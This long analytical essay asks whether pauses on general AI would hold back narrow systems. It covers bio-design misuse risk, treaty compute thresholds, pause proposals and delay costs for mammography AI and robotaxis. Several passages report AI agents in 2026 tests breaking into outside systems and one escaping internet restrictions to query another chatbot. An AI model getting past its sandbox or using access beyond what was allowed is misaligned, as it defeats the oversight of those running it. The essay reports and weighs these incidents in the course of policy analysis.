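A biological design model proposes new protein or genetic sequences that should have a property the user wants. If it fails, the molecule usually doesn't work. Its success is more worrying, because the user could choose a harmful property. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that the models that could speed up drugs and vaccines could also help people develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures. This risk exists even if the model is entirely passive, has no goals of its own, does only one thing and does exactly what its user asks.

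So Ngo was right to doubt that narrow systems are always safe. The example also shows why the optimisation-and-influence account is not enough to decide what to pause. A design model has no more direct influence than a model that reads mammograms, since both only produce information, but a mammogram reading concerns one patient, while a design could in principle affect everybody.

It is less clear how dangerous the models are now. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that the models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. A design also does nothing until somebody makes it, which takes equipment and skill. These limits give some passive protection, because they hold whether or not anybody is watching. But they are much less permanent than the limits on a mammogram reader, since biologists are trying to build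 better models for good reasons. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that the same tools can reduce the expertise, time and money needed for a biological weapon.

The remaining protection comes from safeguards that people have to maintain. Companies can control who uses a model, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. The Belfer Center describes the safeguards on leading general models as mostly voluntary and says that DNA screening isn't binding across the whole private market. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use in Biology* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have done much more to evaluate the risks than to develop practical ways of reducing them. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can no longer enforce most safeguards. Aguirre thinks regulators should assume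 that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model.

Delaying a powerful design model could therefore gain something if people used the time to set up controls, but this doesn't mean every biology program should wait. The Global Risk Index that Zakaria presented rates tools by their capability for misuse, maturity and availability, according to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. These measures can distinguish between models that Aguirre's three properties would group together. For example, a model that only adjusts enzymes for washing powder would presumably score low on capability for misuse, whereas a model that could redesign viruses would score high, and would be more worrying if anyone could download it.

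A pause may not be the best remedy even for the virus model. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, calls AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk. RAND sets out nine ways to reduce the risk and recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, including some that are contributing to current advances. If such protection works, approved laboratories could keep using a dangerous model that nobody else could get. If the model leaks, the case for not building it becomes much stronger, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

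### A general chatbot with tools

A chatbot without tools can only produce text. In *AI* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Aguirre pointed out that the user of such a model decides what to do with the text and can correct the model when it goes in the wrong direction. *Embedding safety in ML development* similarly describes GPT-3 as fairly harmless at the time because it influenced only the person typing to it. Both sources are describing models that rely on a person to act, but a chatbot with tools can often act without waiting for one.

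Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, gave an example that doesn't require superintelligence. He imagined giving a language model access to his email, bank account and Twitter account, telling it to make him money, and going to bed. By morning it might have done 20,000 things, and he asked how he could check them. Aguirre thought it would almost certainly have done something Greenberg didn't approve of, because Greenberg had given it one goal without telling it what to avoid, such as breaking the law. He added that an autonomous system can run at fifty times human speed, or as fifty copies at once, and then nobody can supervise each step.

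Better obedience would solve only part of the problem. Aguirre distinguishes between an AI that is safe and one that is under control. Parents keep their children safe without being under the children's control, while an employee may disagree with a boss about everything and still follow orders. A chatbot that obeyed every user perfectly would be under control, but it would also help a poisoner. Aguirre makes the same point about chemical weapons. Someone with enough money to hire a team of chemists would struggle to find any willing to do something so plainly wrong, but a capable and loyal AI might remove the need for willing chemists.

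Developers reduce these dangers by training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, limiting its tools and monitoring what it does, all of which is maintenance. In tests during 2026, general agents reached outside computer systems without authorisation, which is good evidence that such agents aren't passively safe. The tests don't show that these agents could have caused a global catastrophe, and a weak assistant that books restaurant tables surely couldn't. But nobody can give a short physical argument that a strong general agent could never cause one, as they can for a car. This is the only one of the five systems that raises fears of both misuse and loss of control, and a delay that gave people time to make it safer might be very valuable.

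The chatbot can also change how dangerous the other systems are. The Frontier Model Forum is especially concerned with biological tools "when used in agentic settings", where an AI agent can plan long tasks and operate specialised software by itself. If only experts can run a design model, the shortage of experts partly protects against misuse. That protection weakens if a general agent can run the model for anyone who asks, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A regulator who tested the two systems separately could approve both and miss what they can do together.

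### Narrow products built on general models

Systems are harder to sort because some narrow products contain general models. A traditional chess program makes unexpected moves, but it only ever plays chess, and Aguirre treats this predictable scope as another way to define narrow AI. But a product built on a general model may offer its users only one service even though the model can perform many other tasks.

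For some tasks, there may be no good narrow alternative to a general system. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that it would probably be hard to build a program that writes poetry but can't write essays, because writing a good poem takes so much general ability with language. He thought AlphaFold was different, since predicting proteins seems to benefit from specialised methods that would be hard to get out of a language model. Driving looks like one task but lies somewhere between the two. He says it turned out to be "not that narrow", and his essay explains that a car needs a lot of knowledge about the world to become reliable enough for the road. A program built only to handle lanes and signals may fail when a van drops a mattress or a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

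Making a narrow product more reliable can therefore make it less narrow. Aguirre warns more generally that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also describes a developer who spends half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on a few specialised tasks. The resulting system might be better than any human at those tasks and also have nearly human general intelligence. It could be an excellent medical assistant, but it would be hard to classify as "sponge safe".

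Because large models are expensive to run, developers have begun to "distil" them, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often for a more specialised purpose. A hospital might use a small program that learned from a general model but can only label scans. That program would be as passively safe as one trained on mammograms from the start. But Aguirre's method of measuring computing power would include the large model's training in the small program's total, so a regulator who looked only at the total could mistake the program for a much more powerful one.

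Another supplier might sell the hospital a general chatbot with an instruction to discuss only mammograms. A radiologist might see no difference between the two products, since both take a scan and return a diagnosis. But if someone removed the instruction, the chatbot could write code, plan and answer questions about viruses, while the distilled program could still only label scans. Aguirre's definition of a passive system covers what the system could do "even under modest modification", and deleting an instruction is a very modest modification. The supplier could keep the chatbot narrow by guarding the model and checking how people use it, but the chatbot's safety would then depend on the supplier continuing to do so.

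## Would the proposed pauses stop narrow AI?

None of the best-known pause proposals sets out to ban narrow AI such as a mammogram reader. Most would restrict new models above a certain size or ability, and a small medical program is far below that threshold. Narrow AI is more at risk from how some proposals would affect chips, data centres and research. A hospital that wants a mammogram reader needs someone to train it, chips to run it on and a supplier that stays in business, and a pause could interfere with any of these. Large narrow models are also at risk, because training them can take as much computing as training a chatbot.

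### What each proposal covers

The six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) would have covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wrote that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it added that it was not asking anyone to withdraw products already on the market, and that very few companies could train a system large enough to be affected. It suggested applying the pause to training runs that used more than a set amount of computation, which most researchers then considered a good proxy for a model's power.

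So the letter would not have applied to a mammogram reader or to a dangerous narrow system. The institute's answers mention researchers who showed in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and anyone could have kept training such models during the proposed six-month pause. The Guardian (2023) reported six months after the letter that it had failed to secure a pause, and that its organiser, Max Tegmark, had not expected it to.

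Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *TIME*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of all large GPU clusters. He said that if he could write any law he liked, he might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they weren't trained on text from the internet or to the point where they began to talk or plan. But he would drop this exemption at once if it complicated matters. Even without it, a team could probably still train a small medical program on a few chips, because the ban covers only large training runs and large clusters.

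The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and more than 130,000 people have signed it. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble welcomes innovative AI tools for the health and prosperity they might bring. Read literally, the Statement doesn't restrict any narrow AI, but it doesn't specify which activities count as developing superintelligence. A government that adopted it would have to choose which steps toward superintelligence to ban, and that choice would determine how the ban affected narrow systems.

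Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have tried to specify those steps. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). It would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophe, which they thought might take decades. They listed slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks. Six months later their team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban the largest training runs, require monitoring of most AI chips and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. It would also allow and encourage AI research for particular uses such as medical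 diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a different kind of pause, a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), it would ban new AI data centres until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains, and that AI does not raise electricity prices or damage the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. According to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the construction ban would also cover the expansion of existing data centres. Oladimeji (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez,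 Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, reports that it applies only to AI facilities above 20 megawatts. WRTV, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The mildest proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, reports that he does not want to halt training. He wants outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.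 He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay, published in November. They include testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. An AI system that reads mammograms doesn't build other AI systems, so a limit of this kind would not slow it down.

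| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | What it would leave alone | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All other development, and products already on sale | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, 2023 | New large training runs and large GPU clusters | Small-scale computing, and possibly models trained only on biology | Indefinitely |
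| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everything short of that | Until there is scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt, 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier AI | Systems behind the frontier | Until progress is safe, perhaps decades |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | The largest training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Small training runs, existing models and research on particular uses | Perhaps decades |
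| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | New and expanded AI data centres, and some hardware exports | Existing data centres and any training done in them | Until Congress legislates on safety, jobs, energy and the environment |
| Amodei's essay, 2026 | The pace of improvement in frontier models | Continued training, under outside evaluation | No fixed term |

### Narrow models under the draft treaty

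The draft treaty is the only one of these proposals detailed enough to test on particular programs. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. A developer could train a model without approval if the training took fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal without a special exemption. The 2023 letter would have applied only above the level of GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the treaty's limit is less than a tenth of the letter's.

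The draft illustrates these numbers with the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, a team that trained a mammogram reader on four H100s for two days would use about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifteenth of the amount that requires approval. As an image recognition system, the mammogram reader might not be covered at all, because the draft's notes say that its definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover "obviously-safe computer systems such as spellcheck or image recognition systems".

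A large biology model could exceed the limit even if it were trained only on proteins. Training one on a thousand H100s for two weeks would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit. The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international authority, could exempt it. The draft mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles as possible exemptions, some of which could go above the limit. But the authority would be free to refuse, and either the United States or China could veto an exemption it had granted. If relations between the two countries were poor, a harmless medical project might be delayed for a long time.

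To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would also have to submit its training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the data were patients' scans, foreign officials would need supervised access to medical records. The draft requires them to log that access and forbids them to take data away. A hospital might still refuse to take part, so the treaty would threaten a useful project even if everyone involved agreed it was safe.

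Products built on existing general models could mostly continue. For example, a company could adapt an old chatbot to label scans without permission if the extra training took fewer than 10²² operations. Further training of an old model would become illegal only above 10²³ operations. Hospitals could also keep using general models trained before the treaty, as long as the authority could verify that the chips were doing nothing else.

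### How a pause on general AI could reach narrow systems

The draft treaty would affect narrow AI most directly through chips, because it controls general AI mainly by controlling hardware, and the same hardware trains narrow models. Within 120 days, every group of connected chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that sixteen is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. A medical laboratory with slightly more might therefore have to send its chips to a data centre and use them remotely, as many researchers already do. The move would be inconvenient for a few weeks but would not stop the work.

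The limits on supply could do more harm. The treaty's governing council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. The treaty would ban designing faster or more efficient AI chips and improving how factories make them. The authority could also limit how fast chips work or communicate with one another, and could order them switched off if it could not verify their use. A small medical program would hardly be affected, but a team that expected to train much larger protein models on cheaper chips in ten years would not have those chips. Since the halt might last for decades, the loss could become large, although nobody has measured it.

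The data-centre bill would make computing scarce in another way. A hospital's own machines would fall far below its twenty-megawatt threshold, which is enough power to run something like ten thousand H100s. But many narrow developers rent their computing, and they would have to bid for a nearly fixed supply against companies like OpenAI, which could go on training its largest models in the data centres it already used. The bill is therefore a poor way to stop dangerous AI while sparing harmless AI. The ban on new data centres could also outlast any fear of catastrophe, since it would continue until Congress had dealt with wages and electricity bills too. Universities in countries that failed the export test might be unable to buy American hardware even for harmless projects.

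Developers of narrow AI also borrow methods from general AI. Chatbots and protein models, for example, both use the transformer, an architecture researchers first built for translating text. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, so it might prevent the next invention of that kind. In a shorter version of the proposal, presented at a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues hope the research ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it "must be somewhat broad within AI". Narrow AI would therefore bear much of the damage.

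But the research ban would also protect small projects. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued, the authority would have to keep lowering its thresholds to catch the same models:

threshold after *t* years = 10²² ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, the threshold for approval would be about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and the team that trained its mammogram reader in two days would need permission from two governments. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. If the ban on general research held, the thresholds could stay where they were and regulators could leave small teams alone. A supporter of narrow AI who accepts limits on training therefore has some reason to accept limits on general research too.

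Narrow products that depend on a general model could keep using the existing model during a pause, but they would not get a better one. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have delayed the next model by about six months, while the treaty might keep products on the same generation of models for decades. The delay would be a loss only if a better model would have made the product more useful. That is likely for an assistant that reads scans, takes a patient's history and drafts letters, but doubtful for a program that only finds tumours.

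The effects on investment are harder to predict. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Investors who lost money on frontier companies might avoid everything called AI for some years, including medical companies. Or they might see medical AI as one of the few parts of the industry where growth was still legal. No government has imposed a pause like this, so there is no direct evidence for either outcome.

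Cautious officials could also delay projects that the law allows. Under the draft treaty, the authority's head could immediately change a threshold or the boundary of restricted research for up to thirty days if waiting would be a security risk. Each country would have to punish illegal research severely enough to deter it. Anyone who trained an unauthorised model above the limits would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, even if the model only predicted the weather. A graduate student who finds a much cheaper way to train a model on medical images may not know whether the method would also make general models cheaper, and a careful university lawyer might advise against publishing it. Researchers could ask the authority for a ruling, but that would take time. Such caution seems likely, though how much work it would delay is a guess.

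### Whether people and chips would move to narrow work

A pause could also speed up narrow AI. If companies could no longer train larger general models, some of their engineers and chips would be free for other work. The Future of Life Institute letter proposed a similar shift, with developers refocusing on making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable.

Fairly few people are involved. The draft treaty's notes estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Even a few hundred excellent engineers could make a big difference to a field such as medical imaging. But many of them know how to train very large language models and may know little about tumours. A hospital supplier is also unlikely to match a frontier company's salaries, and a pause would not bring it more customers.

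There is some historical evidence that governments can redirect experts. The draft's notes describe the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and out of other countries' weapons programmes. But this took a special institution and money, and the researchers' old employer had collapsed. The treaty would also make it awkward for AI researchers to move into other work. Inspectors could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research. A medical start-up that hired a famous engineer from OpenAI might therefore be assigned an auditor.

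The Future of Life Institute relies on an older example, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed which experiments to forbid and how to do the others safely. The institute says this led to huge progress in biotechnology. The field did flourish afterwards, but it might have done so anyway. Asilomar is better evidence that the surrounding research can survive a narrow halt than that a halt speeds it up.

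Chips would probably move to narrow AI more easily than people, at least at first. A chip that OpenAI no longer needed for training could run a protein model the next day, and the price of computing might fall. But AI chips typically last only a few years. If the treaty's council limited production, old chips would wear out faster than factories could replace them, and narrow developers would lose their advantage. The authority might also restrict the connections between chips so that they could run models but not easily train them. That would suit a hospital using a finished program more than a laboratory building one. So a short pause on frontier training might well help narrow AI, but decades of hardware controls would be more likely to hold it back.

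The data-centre bill would produce little of this movement, because it would let frontier companies keep their engineers and chips. Amodei's plan might produce more if companies responded to a speed limit by spending more on applications of the models they already had. Neither proposal has taken effect, so both predictions depend on reasoning about incentives.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

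Companies have paused some of their own work, though for narrower reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

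OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause covered some use as well as development. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The August pauses ended within weeks, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has fully lifted the September one.

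There is no good evidence that any of these pauses delayed a narrow application. They applied to the companies' own general models, and mostly to training. A hospital with a separate scan-reading program would not have been affected. The September pause might have interrupted scientists who were using OpenAI's most capable models with tools, and the shelved release presumably delayed some products that other companies meant to build on it. But a few weeks' pause at two companies can't show what a worldwide pause of several years would do. Neither company's pause limited the supply of chips, and customers could keep using older models.

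### Should a pause have exemptions?

Yudkowsky was willing to give up his biology exemption because he thought simplicity mattered more. He wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage, and every exemption gives a rival another reason for suspicion. If an American company said that its enormous model was only for biology, the Chinese government would have to take its word or send someone to check.

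In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, acknowledges that it is hard to verify the difference between benign and dangerous AI. One reason is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A company could falsely call a general model medical, as one of the dialogue's readers feared, or honestly misjudge what its model would be able to do. Yudkowsky's condition is that the biology model must not start talking or planning, but inspectors could only find out whether it had done so once training was under way.

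Exemptions have another drawback, even if nobody cheats at first. Narrow AI needs chips, and a country that keeps its chips could later use them to break the treaty. Scher and colleagues write that if the world got rid of its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country seeking superintelligence might need a decade or more to replace them, which would give others time to intervene. With chips still in use, it might need much less time. They accept this danger because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could reasonably prefer to give up the chips, even if that meant losing narrow systems such as the mammogram reader.

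Exempting systems by size best answers the worry about relabelling, because nobody has to decide what counts as medical. Under the draft treaty, the team with four chips needs no special exemption, because its training run is too small to worry about with today's methods. A dishonest company would gain nothing by calling its model medical, since a model below the limit is allowed anyway and one above it needs special permission whatever it is called. Only large narrow models would remain in dispute, and there can't be many of them at any one time, so inspectors could examine each one closely.

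Inspectors could start with the training data. If Yudkowsky's biology model were to be trained only on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, they could confirm that before training began, then test the model at intervals as it learned. The treaty would let the authority see all the data, request copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if it found anything worrying. These checks would be expensive and might miss something, but they are a much better safeguard than a company's description of its own product.

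A model's size and subject matter are poor guides to whether it can be misused, though. A biological design model below 10²² operations could help someone make a pathogen, and the treaty would not require approval for it. The draft even encourages drug discovery, which was the purpose of the 2022 model that proved able to design weapons. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than every danger from AI, so governments would need separate rules for dangerous biology.

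There is also a political argument for exemptions, since a government would have much less reason to sign the draft treaty if joining meant closing its hospitals' AI programs. The draft takes the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as a model because that treaty promised its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology as well as asking them to give up the bomb. Countries that join the AI treaty could keep using and buying AI chips under supervision, while those that stay out could not buy them from members. But nuclear history also supports the sceptics. According to the draft's notes, North Korea joined the nuclear treaty, left it and built a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired theirs without joining. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI's researchers believe it would not survive even one with superintelligence, so they would watch the exempt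 chips closely.

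## What does a year's delay of a narrow system cost?

If a pause did hold back a harmless narrow system, through a clumsy rule or a shortage of chips, the cost would depend on how many people the system was going to help, how much it would have helped them, and what they could use instead. As a formula:

cost of delay = (people reached per year × benefit per person × years of delay) − what a substitute would have provided

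For example, suppose a program would read the scans of 10,000 patients a year and save ten lives. If those patients would otherwise get no diagnosis, a year's delay leads to ten deaths. If radiologists working without the program would have saved eight of the ten, the delay leads to two. A trial that compares a new system with ordinary care measures this difference, but a company's count of the tumours its program found includes any that radiologists would have found anyway.

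### How a delay spreads over time

New systems rarely reach everybody at once. A program might reach 10,000 patients in its first year, 20,000 in its second, and so on until it levels off at 100,000 a year in its tenth. If it starts a year late, it reaches 10,000 fewer patients in each of those ten years, or 100,000 fewer in total. The delay shifts the whole adoption curve, so the loss equals a year at full adoption, and most of it comes long after the pause has ended. The loss is smaller if hospitals catch up by buying faster, or if something better replaces the program early. If a replacement arrived at the end of the fifth year, 50,000 patients would miss out.

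Withdrawing a system already in use does more harm than delaying one still in trials, if both would eventually help the same number of people. Users of the withdrawn system lose its benefit immediately, and someone may have measured that benefit. A system in trials may not work, so the expected loss from delaying it is the hoped-for benefit multiplied by its chance of success. If one in ten drugs in trials reaches patients, the expected loss from delaying one is a tenth of the benefit its supporters hope for. If the delay overlaps with a wait that would have happened anyway, such as a regulator's review, nothing is lost. When a product stays in use and only its next version is delayed, users miss only the improvement over the current version.

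### Reading mammograms

Breast screening is among the narrow medical uses of AI with the best evidence of benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on doctors' work, ranks the evidence for it and for colonoscopy as the strongest because researchers have tested both in randomised trials. The main breast-screening trial is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

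The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked anything suspicious for them. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The detection rate was 29 per cent higher with AI, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading.

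Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which tend to be aggressive. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. The AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a cut of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth.

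Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse than standard reading, and it narrowly passed that test. The result does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the findings with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type, which is encouraging, but the researchers presented those comparisons only as descriptions.

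Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared stayed at 98.5 per cent. But an extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity whether or not it would ever have made the woman ill. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the group had only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found in that time. Later screening would have found some of them, and others might never have caused illness. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The published results do not include deaths, so nobody can yet use them to calculate how many lives were saved.

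By the formula, a year without the software would mean about 21 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened, with a confidence interval from 62 more to 32 fewer.

The saving in radiologists' time is much better established, and its value depends on whether a region could find a second radiologist to do the work instead. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme that requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, at a time when screening programmes are short of radiologists and new guidelines recommend screening more age groups. Without AI, a region that can find the second reader loses money and time. If it can't find one, women may wait longer for their results, or the region may have to invite fewer of them.

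Delaying the next version of the software might do little harm. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the older version. Some cancers may also be impossible for any reader to find. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even knowing what to look for, they saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the women.

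### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, though nobody has run a randomised trial. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, because it publishes its mileage, unlike most of its competitors.

The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had on similar roads (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). They also had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

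Waymo's own researchers have done much of this work, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that has not yet been peer reviewed, is one such check. The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which was 22 per cent of 736. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles in 2021–24, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused an injury, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

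Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven very little. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, ended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Delaying a company whose cars were less safe than human drivers would have prevented injuries.

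### A worked example: robotaxis in the United States

Waymo's figures let us work through one full example, in which a pause takes all of Waymo's cars off American roads for a year. None of the main proposals would do this, so the example shows what would be lost under an unusually blunt pause.

Waymo reported a total of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of December 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so its cars drove 100.6 million miles in half a year. Assuming no further growth, they would have driven twice that, about 201 million miles, in the year of the pause.

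The low estimate uses the IIHS crash rates and assumes that half of the miles replace no human driving, because robotaxis travel empty between passengers. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. The share of miles driven empty may differ from this share of crashes, but it is the best available guide. Under this assumption, passengers who lost their robotaxi would drive themselves for about 101 million miles.

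The high estimate uses Waymo's own crash rates and assumes that people would drive all 201 million miles. That would be roughly true if every rider switched to taxis with human drivers, since those also travel empty between passengers.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Waymo's cars would have driven | 201 million | 201 million |
| Miles people drive instead | 101 million | 201 million |
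| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Injury crashes with people driving | 150 | 759 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes with Waymo driving | 56 | 135 |
| Extra injury crashes in the year | 94 | 624 |

So withdrawing the cars for a year would cause about 90 to 620 extra injury crashes. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates use different human crash rates. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. That adjustment alone would raise 1.49 to about 2.2. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they depend on estimates, and the company has an interest in the result. IIHS made no such adjustments and instead left out minor driverless crashes.

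Both estimates compare Waymo with the average human driver, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A sober professional taxi driver substituting for Waymo would probably be safer than that average, so the pause would do less harm than estimated.

Deaths are much harder to estimate. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers had about 0.022 per million miles, or about one over that distance, so even a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. At the human rate, 201 million miles would produce four or five fatal crashes, so withdrawing the present fleet for a year would cause at most about that many, even if Waymo's cars never killed anybody.

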